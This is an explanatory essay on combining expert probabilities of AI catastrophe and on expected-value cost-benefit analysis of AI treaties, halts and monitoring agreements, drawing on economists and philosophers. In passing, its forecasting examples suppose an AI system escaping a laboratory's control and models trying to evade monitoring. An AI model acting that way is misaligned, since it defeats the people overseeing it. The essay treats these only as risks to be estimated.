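| Lowest answer becomes one in a million | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Lowest answer becomes exactly zero | 17.2% | 5% | 0% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The expert at 60% contributes 12 of the 17.2 points. If the most sceptical expert's answer were a thousand times smaller, the mean would fall by only 0.02 of a point. The geometric mean depends on the ratios between answers, so the same change would divide the pooled odds by about four. If one expert answers zero, the pooled odds are zero whatever the other four answer. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did answer zero when asked about extinction from AI. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result, which is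 1.1% with one in a million and 0.3% with one in a billion.

The gap between the methods is also large for real forecasts. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 17.3%. One member said their own estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested pooling those figures in the same way.

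Neither kind of sensitivity is obviously a fault. If a sceptic has good grounds for saying one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure should fall. But nobody has a track record of telling those two probabilities apart for an event like AI catastrophe, and under the geometric rule, choosing the lower one cuts the pooled figure by three-quarters.

### When each rule is correct

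Averaging is correct when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance for the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall probability is 55%.

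A government could treat the panel in the same way. It might suppose that one of the five experts has the right model of how AI will develop, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that each credence is the probability of catastrophe if that expert's model is right. The combined probability of catastrophe would then be 17.2%. The expert at 60% would deserve a large influence, because a one-in-five chance that this expert is right already implies a 12% chance of catastrophe. The last supposition is doubtful, however, because experts who say 60% or 0.1% have probably already allowed for the possibility that their own model is wrong.

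Geometric pooling suits experts who have the same evidence but interpret it differently, as Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Under Bayes's rule, a person updates by multiplying the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory's control, and all five experts agree that this is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their credences rise to 0.4%, 3.9%, 17.4%, 50% and 85.7%, with a mean of 31.5%. An official who first averaged the original answers, getting 17.2%, and then applied the same evidence would get 45.4%. The geometric rule gives 15.5%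 in either order.

Dietrich and List note that if the result depends on whether experts see a report before or after their estimates are combined, somebody could influence the panel's conclusion by choosing when to disclose the report. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, logarithmic pooling is the only rule that avoids this problem. Dietrich and List do not find the extra conditions compelling in themselves, and for a single yes-or-no question, the median of an odd number of experts' estimates also avoids it. But with more than two possible outcomes, the median has a more basic defect, because the medians may not add up to 100%. If each of three advisers gives 60% to a different outcome and 20% to each of the others, all three medians are 20%, for a total of 60%.

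The mean has the advantage that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that have this property and also return the experts' own answer whenever they all agree. Under geometric pooling, the answer can depend on how the questionnaire divides up the possibilities. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and the other two 49.98% each. Geometric pooling across all three beds gives the third a probability of 94.6%, which is sensible because the experts have together nearly ruled out the other two. The mean gives it 49.98%. But if an official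 had asked only whether the monster was under the third bed, both experts would have answered 49.98%, and either rule would have given that same figure.

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe that uses the geometric mean of experts' answers could change if the questionnaire had separate questions about engineered pandemics, war and loss of control. Splitting the question may improve the estimate if the experts have each investigated a different danger, but it also lets the questionnaire's author influence the result.

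Officials may want a pooled figure to represent the panel fairly as well as to be accurate. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified only on such procedural grounds, not as a way to reach the truth. Their objection is too sweeping when the experts' answers are alternatives and only one applies, as in the Cambridge example, but it is sound when the experts are all offering evidence about the same case.

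### Shared evidence and extremising

If every member of a panel says 5%, all three rules return 5%, which can be wrong when the experts have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each raises the probability of heads on the next flip from one-half to two-thirds. The combined probability is two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips, because they then have two pieces of evidence for heads.

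Forecasters allow for such separate evidence by extremising, which means moving the pooled figure further from the prior, the probability that everybody would have given before seeing any evidence of their own. If the experts' evidence is entirely independent and they began from the same prior, the correct formula is

combined odds = prior odds × (o<sub>1</sub>/prior odds) × … × (o<sub>n</sub>/prior odds).

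For the panel, this method gives very different answers depending on the prior. If the experts all started from 50%, the combined probability of catastrophe would be about one in five million, because four of them found evidence against it. If they all started from 1%, it would be 95%, because the expert who stayed at 1% found no evidence either way and the three with higher credences found strong evidence for it. A milder correction, which has worked well on real forecasts, doubles the distance between the prior and the geometric result on the logarithmic scale. It would change the panel's geometric result of 4.4% to 0.2% with a prior of 50%, and to 17% with a prior of 1%. The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned specialists showed that there is no agreed prior for AI catastrophe.

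The experts also read the same papers, look at the same test results and know one another's arguments, so extremising would count much of that evidence several times. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows how the right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast needs little extremising when the forecasters work closely as a team and a lot when their forecasts come from widely different sources. It also notes that the amount has to come from a set of earlier questions with known outcomes. No such set exists for AI catastrophe, and a panel whose members had spent weeks debating the subject would resemble the close team. A government therefore has little reason to extremise the panel's answer in either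 direction.

### Weighting experts by performance

All of these calculations treat the five experts as equally reliable. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. It is now a standard tool in studies of volcanoes, nuclear safety and other hazards with little data.

Under Cooke's method, each expert estimates perhaps ten quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate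 from these proportions at least as much by chance.

Suppose that five of ten true values fall in the lower part of one expert's ranges, four in the upper part and one above the range. The standard approximation gives this expert a calibration score of about 0.68. Another expert is overconfident, with three true values below the range, two above it and five inside, and scores about 0.014. Before any other adjustment, the first expert would have almost 50 times the influence of the second. The analyst multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' estimates.

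This could change the panel's answer considerably. With equal scores, the pooled figure would be 10.5% if only the experts at 1% and 20% passed, and 32.5% if only those at 5% and 60% did.

Test questions for AI experts could cover what a large training run will cost next year, how many serious incidents companies will report, or how often a new model will try to evade monitoring in an experiment. The choice of questions would probably determine whose estimates got more weight. In the 2022 tournament, weights based only on questions about AI progress would have favoured the specialists, who gave the higher estimates of catastrophe. Weights based on all the questions settled by 2025 would have changed the pooled estimate mainly by chance, because accuracy on the full set did not correlate with views on long-term risk.

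Questions about accidents and the response to them would be more useful than questions about test scores, because they bear on what the two sides disagreed about in the 2023 debate. But forecasters who predict small accidents well might not predict catastrophe well.

Dietrich and List warn that giving each expert more weight on their own subject can produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. Suppose a computer scientist gives 30% to loss of control, 10% to an engineered pandemic and 60% to neither, and a biologist gives 10%, 30% and 60%. If an official took the computer scientist's figure for loss of control, the biologist's for the pandemic and their shared figure for neither, the total would be 120%.

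### Choosing between expert camps

Philosophers have studied what a person should believe when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with them. In David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both are normally reliable at arithmetic, each should become much less sure of their own answer, and about as confident in the friend's. Adam Elga defended a similar view the same year. He argued that the weight another person's opinion deserves depends on how likely you would have thought that person was to be right before you considered the disputed question yourself.

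Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the original evidence. If one friend did the sum correctly, that friend's answer has better support than the other's. The disagreement is further evidence, which people should add to what they already have, and it need not lead both friends to the midpoint. Kelly also argues that agreement among many people may count for little if they did not reach their views independently.

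The two groups in the 2023 debate finished at 0.12% and 20%, hardly closer than they began. On Christensen's view, they should have moved further unless they had independent reason to think the other side less reliable. Elga allows that people may reasonably keep their views when they disagree about many connected questions, because they may then have no neutral basis for regarding each other as peers. This fits the AI debate fairly well, since the two groups also disagreed about how fast societies change and how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

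Ministers with no expertise in AI are not peers of either camp, but they can still use this advice. Following Elga, they would judge the camps by something other than their conclusions about catastrophe, such as their forecasting records, knowledge of current systems and financial interests. Following Kelly, they would also examine the arguments. They may do this badly where the dispute is technical, but they probably know more than most computer scientists about how quickly governments respond to a disaster. Counting the experts on each side would be less useful, because many may have learned their opinions from the same few writers.

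A minister who gives both camps equal weight still needs a rule for combining their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1.7%.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Some analysts would rather not reduce the experts' views to a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes using two other measures alongside it, belief and plausibility. Both come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

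Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show one is 1/6. Because two sides are blank, at most four can have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who wanted a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because you haven't seen the other three sides.

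An expert's view of AI catastrophe can be expressed as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both give a probability of 25%. Plausibility, which is the evidence for plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Lohn also shows that the two groups in the 2023 debate could have held the same belief in catastrophe (the first number), even though their initial estimates differed by a factor of 250. They would then have disagreed only about the strength of the evidence against it and about how much they did not know. The participants were never asked, so it is unknown whether they did.

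Combining experts' estimates requires an assumption about the confidence they don't assign to catastrophe. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The remaining 85% and 80% could represent either ignorance or evidence that catastrophe will not happen. If they represent evidence, the experts conflict. The amount of conflict is the first expert's evidence for catastrophe multiplied by the second's evidence against it, plus the reverse: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. The experts agree on catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on its absence to the extent of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

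Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 3% but raises plausibility to 32%. An analyst who trusted each expert only 30% would scale down their evidence to match before combining it.

| Assumption about the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
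|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. For people who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, but concedes that the techniques can give strange and varied results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a notorious example involving Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Tammet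 and colleagues interpret the rule's discarding of conflict as an assumption that the two sources cannot both have decisive evidence, so when both are confident, very little is left on which to base a judgement.

Neither rule would handle the five-expert panel well. If all five members claim no ignorance, Dempster's rule puts the probability of catastrophe at one in five million, the same result as multiplying the odds from a prior of 50%. Yager's rule, applied to all five at once, gives a belief of practically zero and a plausibility of 70%. That range represents the disagreement fairly, but it is so wide that a minister would still need some way to choose a policy.

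High plausibility is also easy to misread. Lohn suggests that large figures might motivate stronger policy, but the plausibility of any danger is close to 100% until somebody finds evidence against it, and that includes the danger that a halt would itself lead to disaster, for example by provoking a war. The most useful part of the proposal is simply to have officials ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against, as well as asking for a probability. The answers would show whether an expert who says 5% has studied the question and found the danger small, or has little idea.

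### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A government might not need to combine experts' probabilities if they all support the same policy, but their agreement may be a poor reason to adopt it. Economists usually hold that society should choose an option everybody prefers. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious when people prefer the same option only because they hold incompatible beliefs. In a 2004 paper, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is badly mistaken about the outcome.

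A treaty could have the same defect. Suppose a version of the monitoring agreement required a halt if inspectors confirmed a named dangerous ability within three years. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance of this. On some scale, the sceptic values a halt at −100 and a clean report at +10, because a clean report would end the calls for a halt. A worried expert thinks the chance is 90%, and values a halt at +20 and a clean report at −50, because a clean report would make governments complacent. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected value of +4.5 for the sceptic and +13 for the worried expert, so both support the agreement.

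The agreement is good for the sceptic only if the chance of confirmation is below about 9%, and for the worried expert only if it is above about 71%, so there is no single probability at which both would be right to accept it. At 47.5%, the average of their two estimates, both would be worse off by their own standards.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that unanimity should count only in choices whose results depend on events to which everybody gives the same probability. They proved that if a group follows this restricted principle and maximises expected value, its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. This argument for linear pooling does not depend on the method's accuracy. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the group would still have to decide how much to trust the expert whose estimate is 60%.

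People can also support a policy for different but compatible reasons. The panel member at 0.1% may want states to report AI incidents to help prevent ordinary accidents, while the member at 60% wants early warning of catastrophe. A negotiator can test such an agreement by asking each member whether they would still support it at the other's probability. The sceptic would have even more reason to want incident reports if catastrophe were likely, and the worried expert could still value them for preventing ordinary accidents if it were not. In the inspection example, both would withdraw their support.

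## The expected-value argument

A government that has settled on a probability of AI catastrophe still has to consider what a treaty would cost and how much it would achieve. The standard method is to compare the expected values of the policies, as regulators do when they decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth the money.

The argument for a treaty has four premises. Without the treaty, the probability of catastrophe is p. A catastrophe would cause a loss of L. The treaty would remove a share s of the probability, and it would cost C whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The treaty is worth signing if

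p × s × L > C

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (s × L)

If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, for example, and a treaty costing 10 would halve the risk, the break-even probability is 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. The argument therefore doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, and someone who puts the probability at 3% can support this treaty. Someone who puts it at 50% can still oppose the treaty if they think it would remove less than 2% of the risk.

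### The three policies compared

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has probability p without any commitment. A monitoring agreement causes a loss of 2 units and removes 30% of the risk, while a binding halt causes a loss of 30 units and removes 80%. The total expected loss is then 1,000p with no commitment, 2 + 700p with monitoring and 30 + 200p with a halt.

| Probability of catastrophe | No commitment | Monitoring | Halt |
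|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **1** | 2.7 | 30.2 |
| 1% | 10 | **9** | 32 |
| 4.4% (geometric mean of odds) | 44 | **32.8** | 38.8 |
| 5% (median) | 50 | **37** | 40 |
| 17.2% (mean) | 172 | 122.4 | **64.4** |
| 20% | 200 | 142 | **70** |
| 60% | 600 | 422 | **150** |

Monitoring beats no commitment when 300p is more than 2, so when p is above about 0.67%. The halt beats monitoring when 500p is more than 28, so when p is above 5.6%. The halt beats no commitment when p is above 3.75%. A campaigner who ignored the monitoring agreement would therefore recommend a halt at 5%, although monitoring is slightly better at that probability.

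One member of the five-expert panel would choose no commitment, two would choose monitoring and two would choose a halt. A government that used the median or geometric mean of their estimates would choose monitoring, while one that used the arithmetic mean would choose a halt. The policy therefore depends on how the government combines the same five estimates.

All the inputs are illustrative, and modest changes to them move the thresholds a long way:

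| Change to one input | Monitoring beats no commitment above | Halt beats monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67% | 5.6% |
| Halt costs 100 | 0.67% | 19.6% |
| Halt removes 50% of the risk | 0.67% | 14% |
| Monitoring removes 10% of the risk | 2% | 4% |
| Catastrophe costs 100 | 6.7% | 56% |

The last row matters because "AI catastrophe" covers everything from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction. If 1,000 units represent extinction, the death of a tenth would be 100 units, and only the panel member whose estimate is 60% would favour a halt to prevent it. The calculation also leaves out the value of what inspectors would learn, and including it would strengthen the case for monitoring.

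### How much governments should spend

Published cost-benefit analyses replace the arbitrary units with money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. The agencies estimate how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, often from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

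Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 of a percentage point. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

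The 0.1 is a judgement, which they defend only by calling it a low bar. But the package would break even at about 0.06. Research and governance work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, so by the same arithmetic that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000. This is a strong argument for cheap measures such as safety research or incident reporting. It has little bearing on a halt, whose main drawback is that people would go without the technology.

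The calculation also gives states a reason to act together. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, because it would protect the citizens of all of them.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the usual American value of about $10 million per life, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everybody in about ten years' time. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy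 is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending would be 29.5% of GDP a year.

For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

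Nobody knows how much safety the money would buy, so he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. With the other baseline values unchanged, his approximate test for whether to spend anything gives a break-even risk of about 0.33%. If the panel's probability estimates referred to extinction, the member at 0.1% would therefore spend nothing, while the member at 1% would spend 15.8% of GDP. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises optimal spending only to 23.2%, so small disagreements near the threshold can matter more than large ones above it.

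### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

A halt also gives up whatever advanced AI would have produced. Jones (2023) models this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he chose for illustration. Society has to choose how many years to keep using AI.

Society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. How fast it rises depends on how risk-averse they are. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, society should use AI for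 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that time.

Economists often assume greater risk aversion, which puts a ceiling on well-being. With Jones's coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. Society should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. Even with logarithmic utility, society should not use the AI at all if the yearly risk is 2%, because the ratio then falls to 5, below the current value of 6.

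These results assume that the economy would not grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allowed for other sources of growth and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also allow for ordinary growth. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or produces growth of 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. Four of the five panel members would reject it. But with logarithmic utility the limit is 45%, and with a coefficient of 2 it is about one in 87,000.

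Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make the AI safe if nobody could stop it. With logarithmic utility, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth permanently giving up 87.5% of consumption. This is less strange given that growth of 30% a year would make up for the sacrifice in seven or eight years. They advise caution about all these figures because a single number in their model determines both how much people value extra consumption and how much extinction risk they will accept, and a person's attitudes to the two could easily differ.

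### Lives lost to delay

The low limits on acceptable extinction risk depend on AI producing mainly wealth. Jones found that if AI also helps people live longer, even a risk-averse society may accept a large chance of extinction, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger from AI, has used this to argue against long delays.

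Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a well-aligned superintelligence would give everybody the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everybody, which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

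| Model | What AI provides if it goes well | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, logarithmic utility | 10% growth | 33% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 10% growth | 4% |
| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic utility | 30% growth | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 30% growth | 0.28% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | Lives of 1,400 years | 97% |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 20 more years of life | 33% |

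An expert who put the risk at 5% could favour or oppose a permanent ban, depending on which row they believed. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI might therefore still disagree about a treaty if one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects cheaper goods.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people, or 15% of the present population, would die during a 20-year halt. If the death of everybody counts as a loss of 1,000 units and superintelligence would have saved all of these people, the loss from the halt is 150 units instead of 30. The probability of catastrophe above which a halt is better than monitoring then rises from 5.6% to about 30%, and even the panel's mean estimate no longer supports a halt. But superintelligence might not have arrived during those 20 years, or might not have cured ageing quickly. A loss of 30 units corresponds to a one-in-five chance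 that the halt would deprive all those people of a cure.

Most proposed halts are temporary, and Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting while researchers made AI safer. His basic model can be applied to the panel by treating each expert's credence as the chance that launching today would kill everybody. If safety work reduces the remaining risk by 20% a year, the experts at 0.1%, 1% and 5% should want an immediate launch, the expert at 20% should wait about three years, and the one at 60% about eight. Both would launch when the risk had fallen to 9.8%, because below that level another year's delay would lose more lives than the safety work would save.

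This basic model overstates the deaths during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people alive today are not old. Using the actual death rate would lower the highest risk at which launching makes sense from 9.8% to about 3%, so the expert who puts the risk at 5% would also want to wait.

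Bostrom's more detailed models account for people's preference for earlier benefits and their reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of them, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the actual system. He also accepts that progress in ordinary medicine could change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI.

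The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves out the future generations many of them care about. He also doubts that people would accept the gamble for themselves. He thinks most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

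The second objection is a psychological claim that nobody has tested properly. Bostrom allows for some reluctance to gamble, but the amount he assumes would lower the limit in the simple model only from 97% to about 93%. If Häggström is right about what people want, a government that based its policy on people's willingness to pay, as cost-benefit analysis requires, should use a far lower limit. Old or seriously ill people might still disagree with the majority, since they have the most to lose from waiting.

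How long a halt should last depends heavily on whether future generations are counted. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against other threats to humanity as a whole. In such a model, ordinary deaths are no reason to hurry, because humanity survives them. If other threats carried a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and safety work cut the AI risk by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting until the AI risk had fallen to about 1%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people concerned only with their own survival should accept a higher risk.

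Bostrom says he chose to consider only existing people in this paper and left the wider question for later. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The models do show that anyone who proposes a halt should count the deaths that would occur during it among its harms.

### Whether a treaty would reduce the risk

The share of the risk that a treaty removes has the least evidence behind it. For a halt, it depends on whether states obey and whether AI is safer to build when the halt ends. A 20-year ban that achieved nothing else would only postpone the danger. If the halt has a 90% chance of holding, and safety research during it would then remove 90% of the risk, the halt removes 81% of the risk on average, close to the figure in the example. If both figures are 50%, it removes only 25%. The monitoring agreement removes more than that at a fifteenth of the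 cost, so the halt would not be the better choice at any probability of catastrophe.

A treaty could also make matters worse. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause might backfire:

- Development could move to secret programmes or to states that refuse to join.
- An exemption for national security could shift research from companies to armed forces.
- Countries might accuse one another of cheating and end up in a conflict.
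- If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when it ended.
- A temporary ban might become permanent, or governments might abuse the powers they had acquired to enforce it.

Better drafting can reduce some of these dangers, but it often increases others. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict chips and research as well as training, which makes a sudden advance less likely but requires more intrusive controls. Bostrom thinks that a well-verified international ban would be less likely than a national one to push AI into military hands, but more likely to last too long, since the work could not continue elsewhere. He looks more favourably on a short agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs and admit inspectors.

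The break-even formula can count these dangers against a halt. At the panel's mean of 17.2%, the halt is better than monitoring by 58 units. It would lose that advantage if it created a 5.8% chance of another disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, such as a world war or a permanent global dictatorship. At 6%, slightly above the original threshold, an added danger of only 0.2% would erase the advantage. The case for a halt is therefore fragile in the range where many expert estimates lie, and governments should estimate the chance of a war over enforcement as carefully as the chance of an AI takeover.

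Monitoring can go wrong in fewer ways, but Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could produce paperwork that looks like safety without reducing the real danger. Monitoring that removed less than 0.2% of the risk would not be worth its cost, even if catastrophe were certain.

### Unlimited losses and tiny probabilities

Expected-value reasoning is hard to apply when a possible loss has no upper limit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem and applied it to climate change. Scientists cannot rule out extreme warming, and he argued that as the possible losses grow, their probability may fall too slowly for the expected loss to be finite.

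Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, a loss of 10,000 a probability of 0.2%, a loss of 100,000 a probability of 0.04%, and so on. These contribute 10, 20 and 40 to the expected loss, which grows without limit as larger losses are included. Society should then apparently pay almost anything for a little protection, and cost-benefit analysis can no longer rank the options. If each tenfold increase in the loss instead made it a hundred times less likely, the contributions would be 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and the expected loss would be about 11.

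William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the probability of a catastrophe falls slowly as its severity increases, and if the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin from any source, including asteroids, and no society behaves like that.

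The theorem is a weak objection to a calculation that counts only people alive today, because the worst a catastrophe could do is kill them all. At the value of life that Jones uses, this limits the loss to about 180 years of consumption per person. Counting everyone who might live in the future raises the limit enormously. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom argued that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That implies 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, over a million times the present population.

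With a loss that large and the same cost, the probability of catastrophe above which a halt is better than monitoring would fall from 5.6% to about one in 22 million. All five panel members would then support a halt despite their disagreement. Shulman and Thornley say that this kind of argument goes too far, because it would require people today to accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. They doubt that any democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep its citizens' support.

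The large number of future people multiplies the harm a halt might do as well as the harm it might prevent, so it does not clearly favour a halt. For the panel member who put the risk at 0.1%, a halt removes 0.08 of a percentage point of risk. If it also carried a 0.1% chance of a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction, it would be worse than doing nothing, however many future people there were. With stakes this high, the ordinary harms of a halt hardly matter, and the decision depends on comparing two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

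Philosophers call the underlying problem fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome above the certainty of a very good one. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment devised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and developed by Bostrom. An unarmed thief asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him, but the thief can keep raising the promised reward until its value, multiplied by its tiny probability, exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

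It is surprisingly hard to justify rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a modest prize for certain. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles that starts with a certain prize. Each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly increases the prize, so each gamble looks better than the one before. If every step cuts the chance by a thousandth, it falls to one in a million after about 13,800 steps. Anybody who accepts every step must prefer that last gamble to the original certainty, unless they deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. The only other way out is to refuse some step, however large the increase in the prize. Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher, concludes that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives.

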